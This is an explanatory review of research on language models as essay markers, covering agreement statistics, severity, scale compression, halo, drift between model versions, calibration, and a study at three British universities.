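A study that reports only a correlation, even a correct one, can make a scorer look much better than its QWK would. In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) had six GPT and Llama models mark essays from two of the Hewlett tasks and a set by university students learning English. On the first Hewlett task, Llama 3's scores had a correlation of .57 with the first reader's marks but a QWK of only .30, because the average and spread of its scores differed from the reader's.

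### Small studies side by side

Several smaller studies also differ in the students and kinds of writing they cover. Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment*, had five models mark projects by Italian master's students on a psychology course. Zacharis and Papadakis (2025), in *Can AI Grade Like a Human?*, compared an AI system with two human markers on coursework from teacher-education courses in Greece. Aydin, Kisla and colleagues (2025), in *Automated scoring in the era of artificial intelligence*, used GPT-4o to mark essays by learners of Turkish. *Comparing English Essay Scoring* covers essays by learners of English from a Cambridge collection, and *LLM Raters of Writing and Reasoning* covers school students' written evaluations of scientific evidence. Only the Turkish study is among the 65 studies.

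| Study | Texts | Machine against human scores | Also relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathew and colleagues, first Hewlett task | 1,783 school essays | QWK .01 to .30 | Two readers agreed at .72 |
| Mathew and colleagues, learners' essays | 1,917 university essays | QWK .12 to .34 | One marker per essay |
| Gaggioli and colleagues | 67 psychology projects | QWK −.04 to .02 | Human totals were all between 19 and 30 out of 30 |
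| Zacharis and Papadakis | 91 coursework essays | ICC .41 with one marker, .28 with the other | The two markers agreed at .88 |
| Aydin and colleagues | 590 learner essays | QWK .72 | Professional raters |
| *Comparing English Essay Scoring* | 1,244 learner essays | r = .58 for GPT-4o | Systematic gaps at the ends of the scale |
| *LLM Raters of Writing and Reasoning* | Science writing in three batches | Kappa .73 to .75, then −.05 | Two changes to the set-up came before the fall |

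(ICC is the intraclass correlation. The version here, like QWK, falls when one scorer is more generous than another.)

Li and colleagues found that agreement tended to be higher on public collections, such as the Hewlett and TOEFL essays, than on classroom work. The public essays may have been in the models' training data, perhaps with their marks, and researchers have had years to find instructions that work on them. But the table doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because the Hewlett essays had some of the lowest figures and the Turkish essays, which are not a usual benchmark, had one of the highest.

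The narrow range of ability better explains part of the Italian result. The human totals averaged 26.3 out of 30, with a standard deviation of 2.2, so there was little difference between the projects for a model to detect. The models used even less of the scale. Claude 3.5 averaged 29.1, with a standard deviation of 0.57. With these means and standard deviations, QWK could not have exceeded .19, even if the model had ranked the projects exactly as the markers did.

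The correlation with the human totals was about zero for Claude and the other four models. Each model also marked every project three times, and the rankings hardly agreed from one run to the next. Even for the most consistent models, the published figure implies an average correlation of about .13 between runs. Scores that vary this much between runs can't agree closely with anyone else's. The human markers may also have disagreed with each other, but nobody can check because the university kept no record of who gave which mark.

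The Greek study shows the risk of relying on one marker. The two people agreed closely (ICC .88), but the AI's kappa was .37 with one and .02 with the other, so with a single marker the study would have found either moderate agreement or none, depending on which one it used. The AI scored 2.7 to 3.3 points higher than people did, and one marker was probably a little stricter than the other, which would have widened the gap. The .34 on the English learners' essays is also hard to judge, because only one person marked each essay.

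In the science-writing study, GPT-4o worked from a rubric and marked examples, and a person oversaw the scoring. Kappa was between .731 and .754 in three batches. It fell to −.051 when the researchers removed both the context from the instructions and the human oversight, so the fall can't be attributed to either change alone. If the oversight included correcting scores or revising instructions between batches, the higher figures describe a person and a model working together, and a school that uses the model alone shouldn't expect to match them.

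### Choosing the best result

Many studies try several models or sets of instructions and report the best one. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, measured how this affects the result. They had 18 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, mark 1,000 essays from ASAP 2.0, a newer collection of argument essays by American students in grades 6 to 10. The best model got a QWK of .604. When they instead picked the best model using some of the essays and tested it on the rest, the average QWK was .540 when they picked using 25 essays and .590 when they used 400.

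Small samples make the problem much worse. With 50 essays, Rangel and Davalos found that a typical QWK is uncertain by about .18 either way. If a researcher tries 20 sets of marking instructions on 50 essays, and all 20 have a true QWK of .50, the best will appear to reach about .67 if their errors are independent. Errors on the same essays tend to be correlated, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it.

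The instructions can matter. In *Rating Short L2 Essays on the CEFR Scale with GPT-4*, Yancey, Laflair and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 rated learners' essays almost as well as established scoring systems once it had seen marked examples. But when Mathew and colleagues added two marked examples, the gains were modest and inconsistent.

Two teams that use the same essays and models can get closely matching results. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested two open models from OpenAI on ASAP 2.0 and got QWKs of .299 and .261. Rangel and Davalos got .317 and .268. This suggests that much of the range across the 65 studies comes from differences in what researchers did, and less of it from unpredictable models.

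### What models and people reward

Mathew and colleagues read the essays on which models and people disagreed most. The models scored short, undeveloped essays higher than people did if the essays at least addressed the question. They scored long, well-developed essays with small mistakes lower, and their comments often mentioned the mistakes. An automatic checker found at least one error, usually in spelling, in every essay with the top human mark, so the human raters evidently tolerated some errors. The models' comments contained more praise for essays they scored higher, but this doesn't show that the comments or the scores were right.

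Rangel and Davalos found a similar pattern on different essays. Human scores had a rank correlation of .73 with essay length, compared with .42 for the typical model's scores. The typical model scored the shortest fifth of the essays half a point higher than the human raters did, and the longest fifth 0.8 of a point lower. Scores based on length alone, converted to the six-point scale using 100 marked essays, had a QWK of .688, higher than any of the 18 models.

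If people gave long essays high marks because those essays contained more reasons and evidence, the models are missing something that matters. But people may have been partly impressed by length itself. In that case, the models may be following the rubric more closely than the human raters did, which would account for some of the low agreement. Agreement figures can't show which explanation is right, but the length and padding tests described earlier could.

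Low agreement is easy to raise in a questionable way. Rangel and Davalos averaged the scores of three models, added essay length, and used 100 marked essays to set the cutoff for each score. QWK rose to .758, slightly above the .745 reported for two human readers on the same collection. They advise against using length as a scoring feature for decisions with consequences, because it partly copies the readers' reliance on length. A scoring system that used it would have the same weakness that BABEL exploited in e-rater.

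### Which models the figures describe

Of the 65 studies, 32 used GPT-4, 22 used GPT-3.5, five used Claude and three used Gemini. All these models are now old, and some later studies still use them or slightly newer ones. *Evaluating the consistency between human raters and three AI systems* (2026) used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro to score 92 essays by Korean ninth graders. The models gave higher and less varied scores than the human raters did, and agreed with the human raters only moderately.

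A newer model isn't always a better marker. On the first Hewlett task in Mathew and colleagues' study, GPT-5 mini agreed less with the first reader than GPT-4.1 did (.14 against .21), and Llama 4 agreed less than Llama 2 (.15 against .28). Among the open models that Rangel and Davalos tested in 2026, GLM-5.3 reached .50, below the .60 of its predecessor, GLM-5.2.

The evidence on the strongest commercial models is more encouraging but very limited. Rangel and Davalos gave four Claude models the first 50 essays in their sample. Fable 5.1 reached .748 and Opus 5.5 reached .734, both above the usual .70 minimum, but the interval for Fable 5.1 runs from .59 to .85. An open model, MiniMax-M2.7, reached .610 on the same essays, with an interval from .42 to .76, so the order of the models is uncertain. A study of twelve models in the next section gives a fuller comparison. The main finding of *Machine–human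 agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), a study at three British universities, is that agreement is specific to model, prompt and institution.

### What a study has to report

Li and colleagues call for standard reporting. Emirtekin's 2025 review of 49 studies recommended a profile of several measures in place of one summary figure, advice that *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) follows by separating agreement with people from consistency. Rangel and Davalos add the spread of the model's scores, results for each task and a comparison with length alone. Together with the problems above, these suggest the following minimum:

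| What to report | Why someone else needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, date, settings, full marking instructions and any examples | The figure belongs to that combination |
| Who wrote the texts, for which tasks, and how the human scores were spread | A narrow range lowers QWK |
| How many people marked each text, how their marks became the reference score, and how closely they agreed | A QWK of .40 means one thing if two people reach .45 and another if they reach .88 |
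| Every model and set of instructions tried, and the winner's result on fresh essays | The best of many results is partly luck |
| Results from repeated runs | A model may disagree with itself |
| Anything a person did to the scores or instructions along the way | The figure may describe a team |
| How many texts got no usable score | One model in Rangel and Davalos's study gave a valid score to only 22% of the essays |
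| A confidence interval, and the result for length alone | Small samples and long essays can both flatter a model |
| A cross-table of human and machine scores for each task | Readers can calculate whichever statistic they need |

On a six-point scale, the cross-table has only 36 numbers, from which a reader can calculate exact agreement, kappa, QWK, the correlation and the difference between the averages. If Oketch and colleagues had published one for each task, a reader could have checked the .97 in a few minutes.

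## Twelve language models examined as raters

A cross-table shows how one model's scores differ from human scores on one set of essays, so it doesn't reveal whether another model would have marked those essays more harshly, or whether the same model will mark differently after its next update. Testing this requires several models to mark the same essays more than once.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested six of Anthropic's Claude models, three of Amazon's Nova models, two of Meta's Llama models and one Qwen model from Alibaba on 2,377 essays. Brazilian students wrote 977 of the essays in Portuguese while practising for the ENEM, the national exam that most Brazilian universities use for admission. The other 1,400 are English essays from the Hewlett competition, 350 from each of the four tasks that asked for an argument or a story (sets 1, 2, 7 and 8). Each model marked each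 essay at least three times, except that one Claude model became unavailable before it could mark the English essays. Including side experiments, the study took 110,571 calls to the models and cost about $460.

Sunkavalli pre-registered the study by writing down the hypotheses and the rules for judging them before collecting data. Sunkavalli's own dated records are the evidence for this order, because the copy in a public archive went up only after data collection. The plan did not include the tests of remedies, which came later.

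### Severity, halo and drift

Specialists in educational measurement use the term "rater effects" for a rater's systematic faults. *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (2003) catalogues the effects that researchers had studied over the previous 75 years.

Severity is a tendency to mark lower than other raters or an agreed benchmark, and leniency is the opposite. Halo is the influence of one strong impression on a rater's other marks. Drift is a change in a rater's behaviour over time. A person may grow harsher over a week of marking, and a language model's marking may change suddenly when its provider replaces it with a new version.

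Thomas Eckes, in a chapter of the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009), shows how agreement figures can hide these effects. He describes eighteen trained raters who marked essays from a test of German as a foreign language. Two of them both read 21 of the essays, and their marks correlated at .66 but were identical for only 24% of those essays. Whenever their marks differed, the same rater gave the higher one. The two ranked the essays in a similar order, but one was more lenient.

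### The many-facet Rasch model

Comparing raters' average marks is unfair if each has read different essays, since a rater who happened to get weak ones will look severe. The many-facet Rasch model, which dates from 1989, separates the two. A facet is anything that can affect a mark, such as the writer, the rater or the criterion. In the version that Eckes uses, the model is:

ln(P(k) ÷ P(k−1)) = θ − β − α − τ(k)

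- P(k) is the probability that the essay gets mark k from this rater on this criterion, and P(k−1) is the probability of the next mark down. The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds of the higher mark over the lower.
- θ is the writer's ability, or the quality of the essay if each writer has only one.
- β is the difficulty of the criterion. If all writers tend to get lower marks for vocabulary than for content, vocabulary has a higher β.
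- α is the rater's severity.
- τ(k) is the extra difficulty of getting mark k instead of k−1, whoever the writer and rater are.

The units are logits. At 0 logits the two marks are equally likely, and each extra logit multiplies the odds of the higher mark by about 2.7.

ENEM essays get a mark from 0 to 200, in steps of 40, on each of five criteria. Suppose that θ − β − τ equals 1 for the step from 120 to 160 on one essay and criterion. Sunkavalli fixed the severity of the human reference marks at 0, so a rater with the human standard who is choosing between 120 and 160 has a 73% chance of giving 160. Llama 3.3, the most lenient model, had a severity of −0.38, which raises the chance to 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most severe, had a severity of 2.34, which lowers it to 21%.

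The Rasch model makes two assumptions that fit language models poorly. It assumes that a rater's five marks for an essay are independent once the listed terms are known, but the language models' marks were far too alike for that. It also gives each rater the same severity for every essay, which *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) calls possibly unrealistic. A rater who is generous to weak essays and harsh to strong ones might be given a severity of about zero. Sunkavalli therefore used the Rasch results only as a description and checked them against plain averages. This was easy because every language model had marked every Portuguese essay. The two methods put the models in the same order.

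### How severe the models were

The table shows each model's average difference from the human marks on the Portuguese essays, which are marked out of 1,000 points. A minus sign means the model marked lower.

| Model | Distance from human average | Correlation with human marks | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | .50 | .38 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | .50 | .33 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | .53 | .38 |
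| Qwen3 32B | −55 | .49 | .24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | .51 | .36 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | .51 | .31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | .51 | .32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | .55 | .36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | .52 | .32 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | .56 | .35 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | .47 | .18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | .53 | .25 |

The average scores of the most lenient and most severe models differ by 219 points, more than a fifth of the scale, while all twelve correlations lie between .47 and .56. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both correlate with the human marks at .53, yet Sonnet's scores are on average 149 points lower. Severity affects QWK, but not reliably. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 both have a QWK of .36, although their average scores differ by 71 points.

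The human marks behind these figures are weak. Marinho, Anchiêta and Moura (2021), in *Essay-BR*, copied essays and marks from two websites where students practise for the ENEM, then converted the marks to the ENEM scale. In the real examination, at least two people mark each essay, and a third marks it if their marks differ too much. The collection has only one set of marks per essay, with no record of who or how many people gave them. Silveira, Barbosa and Mauá (2024), in *A New Benchmark for Automatic Essay Scoring in Portuguese*, criticise the available Portuguese collections for inaccuracies and a lack of information about their origin.

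If the website markers were generous to students who were only practising, some of the models' apparent severity reflects that generosity. The 219-point spread depends only on the models' averages, so the reference marks can't affect it. But the reference marks affect the zero point, and random error in them lowers all twelve correlations.

The English essays are better evidence on whether the models are harsh, because two trained raters marked each one. All eleven models marked lower than the raters on all four sets. Averaged over the sets, the difference was between 12% and 31% of the score range, depending on the model. The gap between the most lenient and the most severe model ran from 15% of the score range on set 7 to 33% on set 1. The two human raters' averages differed by 1% or less.

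That comparison favours the human raters in two ways. First, the gap between the harshest and most lenient of eleven raters will nearly always be larger than the gap between two. Sunkavalli allowed for this by comparing standard deviations, and the models' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters'. Second, "rater 1" on a state test is probably not one person. If many readers took turns giving the first mark, their harshness and leniency would cancel out, and the average first and second marks would be close however much individual readers differed.

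Once adjusted for which essays each had read, the average marks of Eckes's eighteen trained raters ran from 3.00 to 4.23 on a scale from 2 to 5, a spread of 41% of the range. Trained people can evidently differ in severity as much as these models do. But a school that uses one model applies the same severity to every student, while differences between human readers partly even out over a large examination.

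A model's severity also depends on the marking instructions. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese rubric, the order of the models from lenient to severe hardly changed (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, was .89). Rewording the rubric for the English essays changed the order more (tau was .56). Asking for one overall mark instead of five separate ones on the Portuguese essays shifted individual models by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human marks. A school's correction for one rubric may therefore be wrong for another.

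### Compression and regression to the mean

On average, the models scored the fifth of Portuguese essays with the lowest human marks 62 points above those marks, and the fifth with the highest marks 216 points below. A faultless scorer would produce a milder version of this pattern, so the models' scale compression may be less severe than it looks.

Suppose readers' marks average 3 on a six-point scale and have a reliability of .70. Some of the essays that a reader marked 5 deserved it, and others got a 5 because of error in the marking. Their average true score is 3 + .70 × (5 − 3), or 4.4. A perfect scorer would therefore give them 4.4 on average and appear to mark them 0.6 too low. It would also appear to mark the essays that got a 1 0.6 too high. This effect, called regression to the mean, occurs whenever essays are grouped by a mark that contains error and the machine is then compared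 with that same mark.

Sunkavalli avoided this problem by grouping the English essays by rater 1's mark and comparing the models with rater 2. In the example, rater 2's errors are unrelated to the grouping, so rater 2 and a perfect scorer both average 4.4 on the top group, with no gap between them. Any remaining trend in the gap from weak essays to strong ones comes from the model.

| Set | Text type | Change in the typical model's gap from weaker to stronger essays | Result |
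|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Argument | −0.72 on a 5-point range | Compression, in all 11 models |
| 2 | Argument | No clear change | None |
| 7 | Story | −3.28 on a 12-point range | Compression, in all 11 models |
| 8 | Story | +2.04 on a 25-point range | The reverse |

Compression is therefore real on two sets. On set 8, the long stories about laughter, the models were harsher on weak essays than on strong ones. Text type can't explain the pattern, because results on the two argument tasks differed from each other, as did results on the two story tasks. Nobody can repeat the check on the Portuguese essays because they have no second mark, so Sunkavalli treats the figures of 62 and 216 as upper limits.

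Rangel and Davalos also grouped essays by human score, so their results have the same problem. Their 18 open-weight models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that people had scored 6, and 2.15 to essays that people had scored 1. A rough correction is possible because the human scores averaged 2.94 and two readers agreed at about .745. If we treat .745 as the reliability, a perfect scorer would average about 5.2 on the first group and 1.5 on the second. Human error therefore accounts for less than half of the gap between human and model scores in each group, and the rest is compression.

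The spread of the scores leads to the same conclusion without any grouping. A perfect scorer's marks would have a standard deviation 86% (√.745) as large as that of the human marks, because they would lack the readers' random error. The figure for the typical model in that study was 62%. But models don't always compress their scores. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, which used essays from the same collection, Llama 3.1 70B reached 90% when its instructions included the full rubric and 71% when they gave only the scale.

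### When a new version replaces the old one

Five pairs of models in Sunkavalli's study are an older and a newer version from the same provider. These are the changes in their average marks on the Portuguese essays, with a 90% interval for the change in QWK:

| Update | Change in average mark | Change in QWK |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +.025 to +.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −.128 to −.090 |
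| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −.021 to −.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +.122 to +.172 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −.013 to +.030 |

All five changes were larger than chance would produce. They had no consistent direction, even within one product line, as Sonnet became more lenient and then much more severe. If a school marked its essays with Sonnet 4.5 one year and Sonnet 4.6 the next, students who wrote as well as the year before would appear to have dropped by 133 points, about three-quarters of a standard deviation.

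Sunkavalli had predicted "silent drift", in which updates would change severity but not agreement, so anyone watching only QWK would miss the change. The prediction failed the pre-registered test, and QWK clearly moved in four of the five cases. The Llama update came close to silent drift, since marks fell by 71 points while QWK hardly moved. The result would have counted as no change in QWK if the interval had been narrower.

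The school may also be unable to keep using the old version. The provider withdrew Sonnet 4 for accounts like Sunkavalli's between the Portuguese and English marking. Sunkavalli found this out through a routine check in which every model re-marked the same twelve essays at intervals. All the models ran on one company's servers, so some of the changes may come from the servers rather than the models.

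Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, removed that doubt by using open-weight models with fixed weights. They had two successive versions of each of three models score 348 machine learning research proposals to test the common belief that newer models mark more harshly. The newer Qwen was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient. The newer Gemma was 0.3 stricter on proposals the researchers had selected as test cases, but only 0.1 stricter on the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. The newer Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it wrote specific comments on each one.

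Zhang and Yang use these cases to distinguish three kinds of change. If only the average score has moved and the texts keep their order, a tester can correct the scores. If the order has changed, no formula can convert the old scores into the new ones, and the texts need scoring again. If the model's scores no longer separate the texts, testers shouldn't use it.

Newer commercial models have changed even more on a different task. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had twenty models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, on a scale of 1 to 4. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, gave a 3 or 4 to 82% of a sample of papers, while Opus 5.5, from September, gave a 3 or 4 to 12%. On another 57 papers, the two versions' rankings correlated at .73, but their shares of high ratings differed by 44 percentage points. When the instructions stated that the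 conference accepts about 30% of submissions, Opus 4.6 rated 92% of the papers 3 or 4 and Opus 5.5 still rated 12%. This suggests that describing the standard to a model may not reliably set its severity, though conference papers differ from student essays.

### Repeated scoring

A language model's marks can change from run to run, so averaging several runs is a sensible precaution. Sunkavalli used generalisability theory, as in the AP study, to find how many runs a stable score needs. One run was enough for nine of the models to reach a coefficient of .80, and the other three needed two. Much of the variation came from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Setting it to zero removed between 38% and 100% of the variation, depending on the model.

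Stability didn't make the models accurate. Sunkavalli measured accuracy by the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared gap between two sets of marks, and compared each model's error with the error between the two trained raters. On set 8, the best model had a lower error than the raters (2.63 against 2.74). On the other three sets, even the best model had a higher error (0.85 against 0.63 on set 1, 0.69 against 0.52 on set 2, and 3.54 against 1.88 on set 7).

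With scores averaged over three runs, Sonnet 4.6 had a root-mean-square error of 243 points on the Portuguese essays. The square of that error equals the square of the model's average severity, 189 points, plus the variance of the remaining differences. Disagreement over individual essays is therefore √(243² − 189²), or about 153 points. Averaging more runs would change neither part much. If Sonnet varied between runs as much as the typical model in the study, an unlimited number of runs would lower the error only to about 242.

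### The halo result and its reversal

Sunkavalli measured halo by calculating how strongly the residuals from the Rasch model correlated across the five criteria. A residual is the part of a mark that the model does not explain by the essay, the criterion or the rater. If a rater's residuals for grammar, argument and structure are all high on one essay and all low on another, one overall impression is probably influencing all three marks.

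The models' average halo was .26 on the Portuguese essays. Trained human raters' halo was close to zero on set 7 of the Hewlett stories and .26 on set 8, based on the separate marks for qualities such as organisation. Compared with the pooled human figure of .15, the models narrowly exceeded the pre-registered threshold for excess halo, but the model and human figures came from different essays, languages and criteria.

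So Sunkavalli had the models mark the Hewlett stories on the same separate qualities and analysed people and models together, and the result reversed. The models' median halo was .19 on set 7, against .36 and .47 for the two human raters, and .37 on set 8, against .53 and .59. No model exceeded the higher human figure on either set.

The human raters' marks were the same in both analyses, yet their halo rose from 0–.26 to .36–.59. One likely reason is that the second analysis included eleven models and only two people, so its estimate of each story's quality mostly reflected the models' marks. When people rated a story higher than the models did, all their marks for it would be higher than expected, which would look like halo. The reversed result is therefore no more certain than the original. Sunkavalli calls the question unresolved and admits that the check might not have been done if the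 first result had gone the other way.

### Calibration and monitoring

The simplest way to correct a model's severity is to have people mark a small sample of the school's own essays, find the average gap between their scores and the model's, and add it to every later model score. Sunkavalli tested this and two more elaborate corrections on Portuguese essays that were not in the sample. The errors are averages over the twelve models.

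| Correction | Essays marked by people | Error, in points out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Add the average gap | 10 | 167 |
| Add the average gap | 30 | 162 |
| Add the average gap | 100 | 160 |
| Match the average and the spread | 100 | 154 |
| Match the whole distribution, rank by rank | 100 | 178 |

Ten essays give about three-quarters of the gain from a hundred. Matching the whole distribution does worse than the simple correction because a hundred essays are too few to estimate every part of the scale accurately. None of the methods gets far below 154, since adjusting the scale can't change how a model ranks the essays.

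Sunkavalli tested how correction affects pass/fail decisions by applying a pass mark of 600 to Nova Lite, the most severe of the cheap models. Without correction, 56% of all essays passed on the human marks but failed on the model's. After correction with 100 essays, these wrongful fails fell to 10%, but wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%. The correction adds about 148 points to every score, which lifts weak essays over the pass mark along with good ones, and Nova Lite's scores correlate with the human marks at only .47. Judged by the human marks, which are themselves unreliable, about a quarter of the students would still get the wrong result. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the models should make such decisions alone.

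Rangel and Davalos used 100 human-scored essays to set new boundaries between the score points of their best model, which had scored nearly every essay between 2 and 4. The corrected scores reached the ends of the scale, but QWK fell from .575 to .538 and the share of essays at least two points from the human score rose from 7% to 20%. The model had given whole-number scores on a six-point scale, so any change applied to every essay with the same score, even if only some of them needed it.

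A school that uses separate criteria needs a correction for each one. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Llama 3.1 70B marked English learners about a point too low for grammar on a scale of 1 to 5, but only 0.12 too low for cohesion. Five essays were typically enough to detect a model's bias in that collection, while the American essays needed anywhere from a handful to 1,460. These numbers are probably too low, because the researchers added five essays at a time and stopped as soon as the result was significant, which made a false positive more likely.

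To reduce halo, Sunkavalli tried asking for each criterion in a separate call, so the model never gave all five marks in one answer. Across six cheap models and 125 essays, the median halo fell from .31 to .16, and five of the six models improved. This takes five calls per essay instead of one.

Sunkavalli proposes that a school check for version changes by keeping 20 essays, having the old and new versions mark them, and testing whether the average difference is larger than chance would produce. Because both versions mark the same essays, differences in the essays' quality cancel out. The gap between two versions on a single essay had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points, so the average over 20 essays has a standard error of about 11 to 23. The check therefore easily detects a shift of 133 points but not one of 19. In simulations it caught four of the five updates at least 86% of the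 time, while detecting the small Opus change took about 100 essays. Correcting each version separately against 100 human-marked essays removed the false 133-point drop, leaving an error of no more than about 13 points in 95% of cases.

The monitor tests only the average, so it would miss an update that raised weak essays and lowered strong ones by the same amount. It would probably have flagged the newer Mistral, whose average also moved. The natural next step would have been to add a correction, which is useless when 93% of the scores are the same. Checking the same 20 pairs of scores one by one would have shown the problem.

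## Undergraduate work at three British universities

Essays and reports count for much of a British psychology student's degree result, and marking them takes academics a lot of time. In October 2026 Giulio Corsi, Maryam Abo-Tabik and colleagues published *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, which tests whether three language models could mark this work at Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham universities.

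According to OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment*, a report from the same project, 125 students volunteered the 761 assignments, which they had handed in between 2022 and 2025. The Cambridge assignments were all exam essays, while those from the other two universities also included research reports, case studies and reflective pieces. Average length ranged from about 1,300 words at Cambridge to 1,700 at Manchester.

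Each assignment had one official mark out of 100. A mark of 70 or more is a First, 60 to 69 is an upper second, 50 to 59 is a lower second, 40 to 49 is a third, and anything lower is a fail. Markers may use only certain numbers. In the 60s, for example, all three universities allow only 62, 65 and 68.

The team marked the assignments in March 2026 using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They chose Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model, because usage limits ruled out some of Google's larger ones. All three companies have since released newer models. The team used 153 assignments to choose the marking instructions and kept the other 608 for testing.

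### Agreement at each university

| | Cambridge | Manchester Met | Nottingham |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignments tested | 106 | 364 | 138 |
| QWK: Claude | .49 | .33 | .41 |
| QWK: Gemini | .48 | .32 | .38 |
| QWK: GPT | .61 | .28 | .35 |
| QWK: average of the three models' marks | .62 | .35 | .42 |
| Rank correlation of that average with human marks | .68 | .39 | .48 |
| Same degree class as the human mark | 61% | 35% | 51% |
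| Typical error, in marks | 7.3 | 10.5 | 6.9 |
| Typical error if every student got the average mark | 9.0 | 11.2 | 7.0 |

No single model was best everywhere. GPT had the highest QWK of the three at Cambridge and the lowest at the other two universities.

The typical error is the root mean squared error. The last row is the standard deviation of the human marks, which is the typical error of a rule that gives everyone at a university the average human mark there. This rule has a small error when the human marks are close together, so a small error means little in that case. At Nottingham the three models together barely beat the rule. They marked two to three points too low at each university, and correcting for that would cut the typical errors to about 6.8, 10.1 and 6.4.

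The QWK for the average of the models is not strictly comparable with the QWK for a single model. Corsi and colleagues calculated QWK from a mark's position in the list of marks that occur, so moving between neighbouring marks counts as one step, whether they are 62 and 65 or further apart. Averaging the models adds steps to the list because it creates marks that no human marker could give, such as 63.7.

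The team judged whether the agreement was good enough by comparing the rank correlations with published correlations between two human markers, which range from .47 to .93. The results for Cambridge fall inside that range, while those for the other two universities are near its bottom or below it.

That range is a poor benchmark for single assignments. It comes from Dracup's 1997 study of a psychology degree. In their review of research on marking, Meadows and Billington explain that Dracup's correlations are for whole units, after combining a student's different pieces of work. Two people marking one essay would probably agree less. Meadows and Billington also describe a study by Laming, in which the marks given by pairs of markers at another university correlated at .47 to .72 one year and .13 to .37 the next. Corsi and colleagues cite only the first year. The models' correlations at Manchester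 and Nottingham are higher than those of every pair in the second year, but this is weak evidence in the models' favour, because Laming concluded that the marking that year was too imprecise to support the degree classes.

Examiners can disagree even more about individual essays. *Double Marking Revisited* (Brooks, 2004) describes a study in which 14 experienced psychology examiners marked the same six scripts. One examiner gave an essay 85, and another gave it 50.

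Errors in human marking also limit how closely any machine's scores can match the marks. If the official marks had a reliability of .47, a perfect scorer would correlate with them at about .69, almost the same as the models' .68 at Cambridge. If the reliability were .93, a perfect scorer would reach .96, and .68 would look mediocre. The study has only one mark for each assignment, so we can't tell from it which reliability is closer to the true one.

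### Twenty-seven versions of the marking instructions

The team varied three parts of the marking instructions, with three options for each:

| Part of the instructions | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | None | The boundaries of each degree class, with a line describing each | The university's full rubric |
| Help with the scale | None | The share of assignments in each class | The same, plus a warning that language models bunch marks in the middle |
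| Method | Give a mark | Judge each criterion, then give a mark | Choose a class, then a mark within it |

All the combinations make 27 versions, and each model marked the 153 assignments using every version. Depending on the version, the typical error ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 marks for Gemini, from 10.5 to 11.7 for Claude and from 8.8 to 9.5 for GPT.

Each model did best with a different version of the prompt. Claude's best version had no criteria, gave the share of assignments in each class and asked for a class first. Gemini's was the same except that it asked for a judgement on each criterion. GPT's gave the class boundaries, the shares and the warning, and asked for a judgement on each criterion. The team used these three versions for the main test.

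The full rubric increased Gemini's average error by 1.3 marks and made no measurable difference to the other two models. The study doesn't explain why, but Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, suggest one possible reason. University rubrics often separate the top levels only by words such as "excellent" and "outstanding". Experienced markers learn what these words mean in practice, which a language model can't learn from the rubric alone.

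Telling the models how many assignments usually fall in each class cut the average error by about half a mark for Claude and Gemini. It didn't make GPT more accurate, and it lowered GPT's marks by 0.9 on average. The warning about bunching helped none of them. It made Claude slightly less accurate and pushed Claude's and GPT's marks down further, although both were already marking too low.

The results for the methods are harder to interpret, because the models were instructed to weigh the criteria or classes silently and reply with only a mark. Nobody can check whether they weighed them, and requiring them to write out their reasons might have changed the results.

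The best version also seemed to depend on the university. Gemini's best version overall ranked 18th out of 27 at Cambridge, where the model's best version included the full rubric. But only 27 Cambridge assignments were available for this comparison, so the order of 27 similar versions depends heavily on luck. Corsi and colleagues accept this, so they chose one version per model for all three universities. There is firmer evidence that different models need different instructions. Gemini's accuracy clearly depended on the criteria and Claude's on the method, while nothing the team varied reliably changed GPT's.

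### Errors that the models share

All three models' marks varied less than the human marks, with a standard deviation between 46% and 83% as large, depending on the model and university. The combined mark was 11.6 points above the human mark for assignments that people had marked below 50, 11.9 points below it for Firsts, and close to it for assignments in the low 60s. Part of this pattern is regression to the mean.

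Chance differences between runs can't explain much of the error. When the models marked 165 assignments five times each, Claude and Gemini almost always repeated the same mark. GPT was less consistent and put 13% of the assignments in more than one degree class.

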